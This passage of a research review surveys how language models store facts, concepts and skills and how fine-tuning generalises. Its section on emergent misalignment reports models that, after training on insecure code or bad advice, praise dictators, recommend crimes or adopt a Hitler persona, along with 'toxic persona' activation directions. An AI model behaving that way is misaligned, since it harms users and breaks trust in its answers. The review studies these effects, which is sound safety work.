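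Calderon and colleagues defend the two definitions by arguing that reproducing a fact in any context is enough evidence that the model has stored it, while real knowledge shouldn't depend on the wording or direction of a question. Their argument is reasonable, as long as nobody treats the difference between the two percentages as a pure measure of recall.

They checked several other choices:

- **The threshold.** They tried five alternatives to 0.5. Even at 0.99, frontier models had encoded nearly all the facts, and at every threshold more than 10% of facts were known only with thinking. This leaves the "one of two" and "all four" rules unchanged.
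- **Which facts they counted.** The encoding tasks have the same answers as the direct questions, so counting only encoded facts could favour direct questions. The reversal results held when they counted all facts, and when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people or places.
- **Wording.** They ran 104 comparisons between the two styles of question and found no significant difference. These compared overall success, so a model could still fail on different facts in each style.
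- **Marking.** A second marker based on GPT-5 agreed with theirs on 98.2% of 4,160 answers.

The article's text may also help a model guess. For example, the passage about Love and Money gives the band's city, the year it formed, and the names and instruments of the three other founders, so a model that knows a lot about Glasgow's music scene could perhaps guess the bassist. The question writer had instructions to avoid facts that the preceding text gives away, and Gemma 3 1B could encode only 14% of the facts, so most of the answers can't be obvious. But stronger models are also better at guessing. Testing models on passages about facts they can't have seen would show how often guessing works, but the researchers' checks don't include such a test.

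If the passage merely helps the model retrieve a fact it has already stored, that supports Calderon and colleagues.

### Answers a model ranks first but never gives

Other researchers have looked for stored facts inside the models. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define hidden knowledge as the extra knowledge that a model's internal activations reveal beyond its outputs. They measure knowledge by ranking. For a question q with a set Ω of pairs, each made up of a correct answer a and a wrong answer ã, a scoring method S gets

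K = (1/|Ω|) Σ 𝟙[S(q, a) > S(q, ã)]

where the term in the sum is 1 if the correct answer scores higher and 0 if it doesn't. A K of 1 means that every correct answer ranks above every wrong one.

Three of the four scoring methods compared use only the probabilities of a model's outputs. The fourth is a linear probe, trained on other questions to tell correct answers from wrong ones using the model's activations.

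One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 9B's candidate answers included two correct ones, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer.

| How the answers were scored | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Probability of writing the answer | 3 of 8 |
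| The same, adjusted for the answer's length | 2 of 8 |
| Probability of "True" when the model is asked whether the answer is right | 5 of 8 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 8 of 8 |

The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first.

Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. A probe that ranked answers using the models' internal states beat the best output-based method for every model and type of question. Its score was on average 40% higher in relative terms, ranging from 14% higher for Llama 3 8B to 57% higher for Gemma 2 9B. For about 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts.

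This is good evidence that the activations hold information the outputs don't show, but weaker evidence that the model could recall the answer, because the researchers had to supply "Volvo Buses" before the probe could rank it. Like the multiple-choice questions, the probe tests recognition. A model might recognise that "Volvo Buses" goes with "Volvo B58" by starting from the company.

The practical gain was also small. Choosing among 1,000 answers with the probe raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy rose to 32.0% when the researchers added the correct answer to sets that lacked it. The models were small, and each question had only one wording, so these percentages may not carry over to frontier models.

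### Bringing out facts without supplying candidates

If a model has stored a fact, we should sometimes be able to elicit it without offering possible answers. Thinking before answering does this, but it could also improve results in other ways. Calderon and colleagues considered whether thinking merely makes answers more varied, so that at least one of the eight is more likely to be right by luck. In models trained to think, it also increased the number of questions they answered correctly nearly every time, which greater variety can't explain. Gemma models told to reason step by step were more likely to get at least one answer right, but less likely to be right consistently.

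They also point out that thinking recovered far fewer of the facts that models hadn't encoded (5% to 20%). That fits the idea that thinking retrieves stored facts, although unencoded facts are probably also harder to infer. Some of the recovered facts would have passed if the researchers had asked again without thinking, because a question that fails with four correct answers out of eight might pass with five in a second round.

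Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Thinking to Recall*. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the length of the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on simpler questions about people and things. Writing the sentence once helped less, so the benefit wasn't just from switching to thinking mode. The repeated sentence contains no facts or candidate answers, so the extra correct answers must have come from the weights. As in the two-hop tests, meaningless text let the model do more computation, though beyond a certain length it made the results worse.

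Real thinking worked better than filler because the model also wrote out related facts, which helped it recall the answer. With thinking off, Gemini gave a wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. When it could think, it listed the kings in order and got the answer right. It also succeeded with thinking off when Gekhman and colleagues put the list in the prompt without the statement that revealed the answer. Writing out facts is risky if the model makes them up. On the simpler questions, 71.1% of answers were correct when every fact in the thinking was true, compared with 32.2% when at least one was false. Part of that difference arises because hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but some of it remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question.

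*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained to reason don't, by default, reason as well as they could when they need to recall a fact, and that reinforcement learning can improve that reasoning.

Reinforcement learning can also improve recall when models answer without reasoning first. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, rewarded three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters for correct immediate answers, then tested them after removing every test question about a fact that appeared in this training. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, rose from 30.2% to 46.4%, and the average relative gain across three sets of questions was about 27%. The training couldn't have taught the models the answers, so they must have recalled more of what they had already stored. Some of the gain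 may come from learning what kind of answer to give, but the gain carried over to other sets of questions with different styles.

Yang and colleagues sampled each question 128 times before this training to see which answers it brought out. Among questions the models initially got wrong, training fixed about 52% of those where the correct answer had appeared 9 to 16 times, but only 6% to 13% of those where it had never appeared. The models could usually find the same answers before this training if given 256 attempts. Training mostly turned correct answers from rare guesses into first choices. It brought no real improvement on SimpleQA, where the models started with only 4% to 5% correct.

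## Are concepts and skills fragmented as well as facts?

Small models trained on routes or puzzles can become very good at a task and still fail on versions of it that look easier or almost the same. In these models, then, partial generalisation extends from facts to skills. Large language models also use concepts inconsistently, but nobody has shown that fragmented storage is the cause. Karpathy's 2023 remark about partial generalisation would cover both skills and concepts, though his only example was a fact.

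### Defining a concept and using it

GPT-4o could explain what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, but when it had to write text in that scheme, it produced words that don't rhyme. When asked whether those words rhyme, it correctly answered that they don't. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) names this kind of failure after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

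Their argument starts from exams for people. Let f be someone's interpretation of a concept, which labels every possible example or definition as valid (1) or invalid (0), and let f* be the correct interpretation. A keystone is a small set S of questions for which the following holds for every person:

if f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S, then f = f*

A short exam can test whether people understand a concept because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. If a model can misunderstand a concept in ways that no person would, it may answer every question on the exam correctly and still misunderstand the concept.

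Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models that can define a concept can also apply it. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. Each model then had to use the concepts it had defined correctly in three tasks: classifying examples, generating an example that met certain constraints, and editing an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept. The "potemkin rate" is the share of wrong answers on these tasks, but the researchers doubled it for classification so that random yes-or-no guessing would give a rate of 100%. The table gives error rates without the doubling.

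| Model | Classify | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven models | 28% | 40% | 40% |

The published rate for classification is 55%, but this is double the actual error rate, so just over a quarter of the answers were wrong. The rates for generation and editing were not doubled, and the models failed about 40% of those tasks. A forum post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the doubling inflates the numbers, but it mistakenly halves all three columns.

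The post's other objections are harder to answer. Students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and the study didn't give people the same tasks, so we don't know how much worse the models are than people. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but a few examples don't show how often models make them. They also tried a stricter keystone, which required several correct classifications as well as the definition. Models that passed it did only slightly better on further questions, which partly answers the complaint that a definition alone is too easy.

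Another of their tests needs no human marking. A model writes an example or a non-example of a concept, then judges in a separate query whether it fits. Without doubling, GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time and o3-mini, which reasons before answering, about 2%. But reasoning didn't help on a related test, in which models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and marked their own answers. The disagreement rate was 33% for o3-mini and 23% for GPT-4o. Mancoridis and colleagues call the second test's result a lower bound on potemkins, since a model may also approve its own wrong answers. But the result also includes other errors, such as slips in arithmetic, so it is only a lower bound on errors in general.

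All these models date from 2024 or early 2025. The results resemble the earlier finding that models could recite two facts but not compare them. However, defining a concept and applying it are very different tasks, so a gap in performance between them doesn't necessarily mean the concept is stored in pieces.

### Two routes to the same junction

A more direct test is whether a model treats a situation the same way however it arose. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers from scratch on directions through Manhattan, based on the start and end points of real taxi rides. Each training text gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new trips, and its next turn was nearly always legal.

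Legal moves are weak evidence of a map. Suppose Connect-4 is played on a grid with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, but its move is legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

Vafa and colleagues therefore looked further ahead. Anyone with access to a model's probabilities can repeat their main test:

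1. Choose a junction and a destination.
2. Write two different routes that lead to the junction, each headed by its origin and the chosen destination. Use only routes in which the model gives every turn a probability above 1%.
3. Give the model each route, and list the continuations in which every further turn has a probability above 1%. (There are too many to list in full, so set a maximum length.)
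4. Score the pair 1 if the two lists match and 0 if they don't.
5. Average the scores over many pairs.

A model with a true map would score 100%, because the streets ahead don't depend on how the driver got there. A companion test takes the onward routes that are possible from only one of two junctions, and measures how many the model correctly accepts from that junction and rejects from the other. The researchers also forced detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with another legal one.

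| Routes in training | Same junction | Different junctions | Valid trips with a 10% chance of a random detour at each turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Shortest after random changes to street lengths | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random walks | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Even a 1% chance of a detour at each turn cut the shortest-route model's valid trips from 99% to 69%.

The same-junction score is strict, because a pair fails if even one turn falls on different sides of the probability threshold, such as 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after the other. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes such thresholds as sensitive and proposes a method that avoids them. The random-walk model scored 50% but coped with almost every detour, so its score can't mean that half its map was missing. The detour results don't depend on a threshold, though, and they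 confirm that the other two models had no reliable map.

Random walks reach the same junction in many more ways than shortest routes do, much as varied biographies present the same fact in many orders. The random-walk model also had the most training data, but data and size can't explain the whole difference. The model in the middle row was just as large and was trained on ten times as many routes as the shortest-route model, but it did no better. In the board game Othello, a model trained on synthetic games passed both tests, while one trained on championship games failed them.

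Large language models showed a similar gap on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it usually gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were allowed, and scored 21%.

### Orbits without gravity

A later study, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model that predicts orbits has learned the law behind them. The researchers trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of planets' positions were almost perfect. They then fine-tuned it to give the gravitational force on a planet, and used a program to search for the formula that best described its answers. Newton's law is

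F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), in which distance plays no part.

A planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, so its positions alone aren't enough to determine the force on it. To make the task possible, Vafa and colleagues included two force readings from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data, which left distance as the only variable. A simple method, given the true masses and positions, recovered Newton's law every time. The five formulas need not be five laws stored in the model, because a formula search on poor predictions may well return a different formula for each sample.

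Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the model's design. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so neighbouring positions began training with unrelated representations. Even after training, the model had only a rough map of space, which made distances hard to work out. Liu and colleagues switched to continuous coordinates, added noise to the training data to keep errors from building up, and varied how many past positions the model could use.

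A linear probe could read the dimensions of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly from the activations of a model given 100 past positions, but it could read the force less well. For a model given only two positions, the reverse was true. The first model resembles Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses, and the second resembles Newton's. The first model also made better long-range predictions.

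A model can therefore have a coherent account of orbits without having learned Newton's law. The result for two positions is less surprising than it sounds, because two positions give the planet's velocity, and the model then needs the force to predict the next position. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether either model could use what it had learned on a new task.

### The solved puzzle that a model can't leave alone

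*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) gives the clearest small example of a fragmented skill. "Jagged intelligence" refers to the uneven boundary between what AI can and can't do, which often separates tasks that people would expect to go together.

Bhatia trained a small GPT, the type of model behind ChatGPT, on the 15-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Its vocabulary had 17 tokens: one for each tile, one for the empty square and a full stop. Each training text began with 16 tokens describing a scrambled board, followed by the number of each tile moved and a full stop once the puzzle was solved. A conventional program supplied solutions to a million random boards.

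On 2,996 of 3,000 new boards, the model played exactly the same moves as that program. It solved two of the other four by a different route and failed on two. It can't have memorised the answers, because there are more than ten trillion possible boards.

Bhatia then gave it a board one move from the solution. The model made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that couldn't move. It did the same when the board was already solved and it only had to write a full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%, so no other option was nearly as likely.

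Bhatia attributes this to the training data, from which the model learned to solve well-scrambled boards. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a training set of a million starting boards probably contains none that easy.

The model had, however, seen the solved board a million times, because every training text ends there. When it reached that board through its own moves, it correctly stopped. When the same board appeared as the first 16 tokens, it kept playing. As in the taxi test, the model treated two sequences differently even though they led to the same position.

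### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, propose fractured entangled representation as a general explanation for such failures. A representation is fractured if a network uses several separate mechanisms where one would do, and entangled if mechanisms for unrelated things interfere with each other. For example, a network might count bricks and apples by different methods (fractured), and the kind of object might affect the count (entangled).

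They demonstrated this with networks that each draw a single picture. The network takes the coordinates of a point and its distance from the centre, and returns the point's colour. The finished picture therefore shows the network's output for every possible input, and researchers can also display each internal unit's activity as a picture.

One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors picked images they liked and a program made new ones by altering the networks that generated them. After many generations, this process produced a network that draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues gave a network of the same design random weights and trained it to copy the skull by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that is also used to train language models. The trained network's image looks identical to the Picbreeder skull.

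The networks are very different inside. In the bred network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network's internal pictures are irregular and patchy, and their two halves match only in the final output. Changing one weight in the bred network might open the skull's mouth or make it wink, whereas such changes in the trained network distorted the whole skull.

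This proves that identical behaviour can come from very different internal structures. It is much weaker evidence about language models, because training a network to draw only one skull does little to make it learn that skulls are symmetrical, whereas a language model is trained on millions of texts that contain the same regularities. Kumar and colleagues ask, without answering, what would happen if a network had to draw trillions of skulls. They conjecture that the order of learning matters, since symmetry appeared in the bred line long before the skull did, while a language model learns arithmetic and calculus at the same time.

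Their evidence from language models consists mainly of odd failures. GPT-3 correctly added up three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three attempts, but each time it counted three chickens, two ducks and four geese as ten animals. GPT-4o could replace every second number in a list but not every second word in a sentence. The second comparison is less convincing, because replacing a word, unlike replacing a number, affects the grammar of the words around it.

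GPT-4 no longer made the mistake with the animals. Kumar and colleagues point out that it might have acquired a single method of counting, or might just have enough separate methods to cover more cases. That is fair, but it means behaviour alone can't refute the hypothesis, because a failure counts in its favour while the disappearance of the failure doesn't count against it. Researchers therefore have to look inside the model.

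### Evidence for shared machinery

Researchers who look inside models find both shared and fragmented structure. Liu and colleagues note from earlier work that language models contain something like a map of the world. Language models also represent many concepts similarly across languages. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* cites studies that read the state of the board from the activations of Othello and chess models, and others that found these Othello representations affect what the model does. It also cites a finding that an Othello model's knowledge of the game is fragmented.

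These findings are compatible because a model can keep one representation of the board and update it with hundreds of narrow rules. Kumar and colleagues quote one such rule that applies only when a player has just moved to square A4 and two particular neighbouring squares are occupied.

The achievements of current models are a stronger challenge. By late 2026, AI systems had proved open mathematical conjectures and could work on software for hours without help. One inconsistent step can ruin a proof, so a system that had only disconnected scraps of mathematics would be unlikely to produce a long one. But these systems generate reasoning before they answer, so they can combine pieces of knowledge that may be separate in the weights. A proof, like any single right answer, also doesn't show whether the system could use the same skill from another starting point.

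The business professor Ethan Mollick tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its release. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judged that the model's unevenness was "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". From a single prompt, the model worked out how to control a small USB keyboard with no public instructions and wrote six games for it. It also rebuilt a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and Mollick found no major errors in it.

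The weaknesses Mollick found were in taste and judgement. The first version of the course was accurate but dull, and the next was a children's game. The model had gone through Auden's published criticism, but when it explained why a poem's rhythm or choice of words mattered, it didn't consider what Auden had said. It fixed each problem within minutes of being told, but noticed none of them itself. Mollick wasn't always sure whether to blame the model, his own instructions or a difference in taste.

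This is one experienced user's opinion, based on a handful of projects, and it concerns what the model produces rather than how it stores knowledge. But it suggests that examples like GPT-3's miscounted geese are a poor guide to the newest models. Uneven skills may also show up in harder tests. In *TempoBench* (2025), frontier models got 75% to 96% of steps right when simulating a system's behaviour. When they had to identify the conditions that caused an outcome, at most 66% of the conditions they named were right. People also find it harder to identify causes than to follow steps, so this gap alone isn't evidence of fragmentation.

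### Why good performance and separate pieces can coexist

Training rewards correct outputs, largely regardless of how a model produces them. If a model uses one mechanism to add numbers correctly in physics texts and another in calculus texts, it predicts both kinds of text as well as it would with a single mechanism. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the more general point that two representations can agree on all the observed data and still differ under intervention.

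Ordinary tests can easily miss the difference, because they mostly sample the same situations as the training data. In the 15-puzzle, a model that failed on every board within 20 moves of the solution would lose only about 0.00003 percentage points of accuracy on random boards. A test of 3,000 random boards has roughly one chance in a thousand of including such a board. More training data fills more of the gaps, so performance can keep improving whether or not the separate mechanisms merge.

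The claim that a skill is fragmented can be tested. Suppose researchers taught a model a new method of arithmetic using only physics problems. If the skill is fragmented, the model should keep using the old method in calculus. If it switches to the new one there too, the two subjects probably share a mechanism. Researchers could also disable the parts a model uses to count pencils and check whether it can still count geese. If both abilities fail while unrelated ones survive, that is evidence against separate counting mechanisms.

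The taxi test can be adapted in the same way, by describing one situation through two histories and comparing what the model does next. Situations that are rare in the training data would be the most informative, because the model is least likely to have learned a separate response to each history. Consistent behaviour in those situations would be hard to explain without some shared representation.

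## When does training generalise further than expected?

Training tends to generalise furthest when a model can predict a whole set of examples better by making a single change towards something it already represents. Models trained only on distances to an unnamed city have named the city, and models trained on insecure code have given malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. These results are compatible with the reversal curse, because most of the test questions contain the same cue as the training texts or need no cue.

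### A city known only by its distances

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos code names such as "City 50337". They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 short statements per city, each giving its distance or compass direction from a known city. One statement put City 50337 about 11,800 kilometres from Santiago. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so the model couldn't guess from a near neighbour, and the researchers added errors of up to 200 kilometres so that it couldn't match a memorised figure. They did give the model one hint by telling it in its instructions that the codes stood for real cities.

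Ten models trained this way named the right city 56% of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning. Choosing among the five at random would give 20%. They also gave the right local food a probability of 57% when the other four options came from neighbouring countries. This question takes two hops. The first was new to the models, and the second, from a country to its food, was probably familiar from pretraining.

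In another task, GPT-3.5 was trained on individual input-output pairs from 19 functions with meaningless names. It could then write definitions for most of the simple functions, and it also did well with less common ones such as x + 883. It could work out an input from an output too, although it had been trained only in the other direction. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that the reversal curse doesn't apply here because the model learned during pretraining how to invert functions. Subtracting 14 undoes adding 14 for any number, whereas there is no rule for getting from "the composer of Abyssal Melodies" to Uriah Hawthorne.

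The other results were weaker. On questions that applied one function after another, the models beat the baseline by only 6 points. Some models were trained on single flips of a biased coin, then asked whether it landed on its favoured side 70% or 80% of the time. They all preferred 80%, but those trained on the 80% coin gave that answer a higher probability. These probabilities were enough to identify which coin 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models had seen, so the weights held information that the models' preferred answers didn't reflect.

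Fine-tuning on the statements in these tasks also worked better than putting them in the prompt, the opposite of what Lampinen and colleagues found for stated facts. With up to 200 of the statements in its prompt, GPT-3.5 did no better than the baseline at identifying cities. Unlike a stated fact, which the model can read directly from the prompt, a city has to be worked out from many measurements, and the model wasn't allowed to write out its reasoning. The prompt held far fewer statements than the training set, but increasing the number from 10 to 200 hardly helped.

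The choice of famous cities matters a lot. When the hidden city was Ankara, the models identified it as Istanbul, even after training on distances to nearby Turkish cities. Poor precision can't fully explain this, because the models could distinguish London from Paris, which are about as far apart as Ankara and Istanbul. The models seem to have picked the better-known city in roughly the right place.

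### What fine-tuning adds to the model

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated the city and function tasks on Gemma 3 12B, a newer open model. Fine-tuning all its layers produced almost no correct answers to the new kinds of question, perhaps because the model overfitted. Training just one layer worked well for the function 3x + 2 and to some extent for Tokyo. They picked the best layer after trying many, so the result overstates how well training a typical single layer works.

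They then looked at what the trained layer added to the model's activations. It added nearly the same direction everywhere, even in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. This suggested that fine-tuning had learned a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that pushes the activations towards some concept. To check, they froze the model and trained only such a vector v. For the cities and functions, they added it to the activations h at the code name, which amounts to minimising

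L(v) = −Σ log P(dᵢ | h + v)

where each dᵢ is the answer in one training example. This worked as well as fine-tuning or better.

The formula suggests why thousands of distances can teach a model the name of a city. The same v appears in every term, so a vector that makes the code name work like "Tokyo" improves all the predictions at once. A question about the city's food also contains the code name, so it benefits from v too. The question "Who composed Abyssal Melodies?" doesn't contain Uriah Hawthorne's name, so a vector attached to his name would do nothing for it. (The learned vectors bore little resemblance to the plain difference between the code name and the real one, so the model has many ways of getting there.)

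Some training sets teach a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular cue. Gemma learned one such behaviour almost perfectly, but did badly when asked whether it had that behaviour.

Success may also depend on which saved version of a model researchers test. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the city, function and insecure-code experiments on versions of OLMo 3 saved at different points in pretraining. The ability to generalise appeared and disappeared between versions, although scores on ordinary benchmarks were stable. In a related test, they put about 90 harmless biographical facts about Hitler in the prompt. Late in training, the largest model identified him about 90% of the time. On questions that needed a further step, such as his doctor's name, its accuracy swung between 20% and 95% from one saved version to the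 next. There were only five such questions, but swings that large make any replication on a single finished model hard to interpret.

### From insecure code to malicious advice

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The models then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about other things, which they called emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that this happened in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. The 20% figure is better known, but 6% is a fairer estimate of how often the effect occurred.

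The effect largely disappeared in a control where the requests presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course. The insecure code alone therefore can't explain the change, since the control differed in the apparent intention of whoever wrote the code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) adds that secure code didn't produce the effect either, and that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

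In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI confirmed the effect on GPT-4o. They trained models on either correct or incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Only incorrect advice led to broad misalignment, and it did so for every subject. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, and after reinforcement learning, where the model receives only a score for each answer. Because a score carries much less information than a written example, the researchers suspect that training makes use of something already in the model.

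Researchers compared GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning and found a direction they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar directions in four open models. They searched a million web documents for the likely source of these directions and found stories about villains and domination.

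Nadaf tests two explanations for why fine-tuning on bad examples of a narrow task also changes a model's behaviour elsewhere. The first is that the model treats the examples as evidence about their author and imitates that author in every context. The second is that some of the weight changes that help with the narrow task happen to affect other behaviour. Nadaf extracted a set of persona directions from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect.

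Blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so it had nothing to generalise. The result is therefore weaker support for the persona explanation than it seems. The security-course control also failed in this model's written answers. Between 4.5% and 8.0% were misaligned after the educational version, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% after the ordinary one. The expected difference appeared only in the first training step's effect on probabilities. The OLMo 3 results are even harder to explain, since training on insecure code left some of Wen and colleagues' saved versions more misaligned and others slightly safer.

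### Birds, sports teams and goblins

Betley and colleagues later found the same kind of spread without any harmful content and called it weird generalisation. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) reports that a model trained to give nineteenth-century names for birds began to act more generally as though it lived in the nineteenth century.

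A shift of this kind can happen without training. Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, put harmless facts about Hitler's life in the prompt of Llama 3.3 70B. After about ten facts, the model began to identify as Hitler, and its alignment score on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to about 53. Since the weights didn't change, the model must already have been able to connect the facts to Hitler, and Hitler to a way of answering.

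Terry's own experiment shows the risk of explaining such results after the fact. One copy of Qwen2.5-32B learned to favour sports teams from the American South, and another to favour teams from coastal states. Terry predicted that the first would become more conservative and the second more liberal. Both changed their political answers, but in much the same way, with no clear lean. The training may have taught them to express opinions, which the original model avoided, or made them less coherent.

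OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a milder case, in which its models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. This happened because a reward meant to encourage ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality also happened to favour metaphors about creatures. During training, these mentions grew by nearly the same proportion in answers without that personality as in answers with it.

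The spread was still far from complete. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so goblins came up roughly 80 times as often in its responses as in others. Some of the spread may not have been generalisation. Developers reuse models' outputs as training texts, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, so that model could have learned the habit directly.

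### Predicting how far a behaviour spreads

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained 120 models on habits such as mentioning goblins or flattering the user, each under one of 15 system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation). They defined the narrowness of a habit as

Δ = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

Habits learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, while some learned under more unusual prompts did not. Habits tended to spread less when the prompt moved the model's activations further from their default state. The correlation was 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other, which leaves about half or more of the variation unexplained. But when the researchers first trained a model to respond to a "playful" prompt as it would by default, flattery learned under that prompt spread much further,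 with Δ falling from 26.0 to 5.6 points. For the goblin habit, Δ fell only from 61.9 to 51.3.

The spread from one subject to another is surprisingly regular. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe or flattering answers in one subject and tested them on others. For each pair of subjects, the results fell close to the line

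Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in)

where p_in and p_out are the rates of the behaviour inside and outside the training subject, and Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. With invented values of α = −0.5 and β = 0.7, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would give them to 31% of questions about home repairs, and one at 90% would reach 65%. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line. Training only the last three layers made the line flatter for unsafe answers, so less of the behaviour spread, but made little difference for flattery.

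Reversed facts behave nothing like this, since Berglund and colleagues' models learned the direct answers without improving on the reverse ones.

People are poor at predicting such side effects. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, showed machine-learning researchers samples of training sets and asked which behaviour each set would cause. The researchers were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model scored 86%, so the samples do contain clues. Many of the sets were selected because their effects are hard to spot, so the scores don't show how often ordinary training has hidden effects.

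### Training texts related by meaning

Larger models seem better at this kind of generalisation. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four hidden-information tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave to both. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* offers a possible reason. In larger models, up to 52 billion parameters, the training texts that most influenced an answer were more related to it in meaning, instead of just sharing its words, although word order still mattered.

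The reliability of influence functions is open to doubt. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that they performed poorly in most tests, partly because a change in a model's weights needn't produce a matching change in its behaviour. The trend with model size is plausible, but it needs support from experiments that retrain models.

### Why these cases and not reversed facts?

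Three proposals might explain why training generalises widely in some cases but not in others. Perhaps it generalises further when many documents point to one hidden variable, such as a city or the character of an author. Perhaps a change of style or persona is easier to learn than a new fact. Or perhaps training can only bring out answers the model was already likely to give. The table applies each proposal to six cases.

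| Case | Did training generalise? | One hidden variable? | Style or persona? | Answer likely beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous city behind a code name | Often | Yes | No | Fairly |
| Ankara behind a code name | No | Yes | No | Less than Istanbul |
| The function x + 883 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bad car advice, then a question about money | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chess ranking of five Americans, names swapped | No | Yes | No | Yes (true or false) |
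| Invented celebrities, reversed | No | No | No | No |

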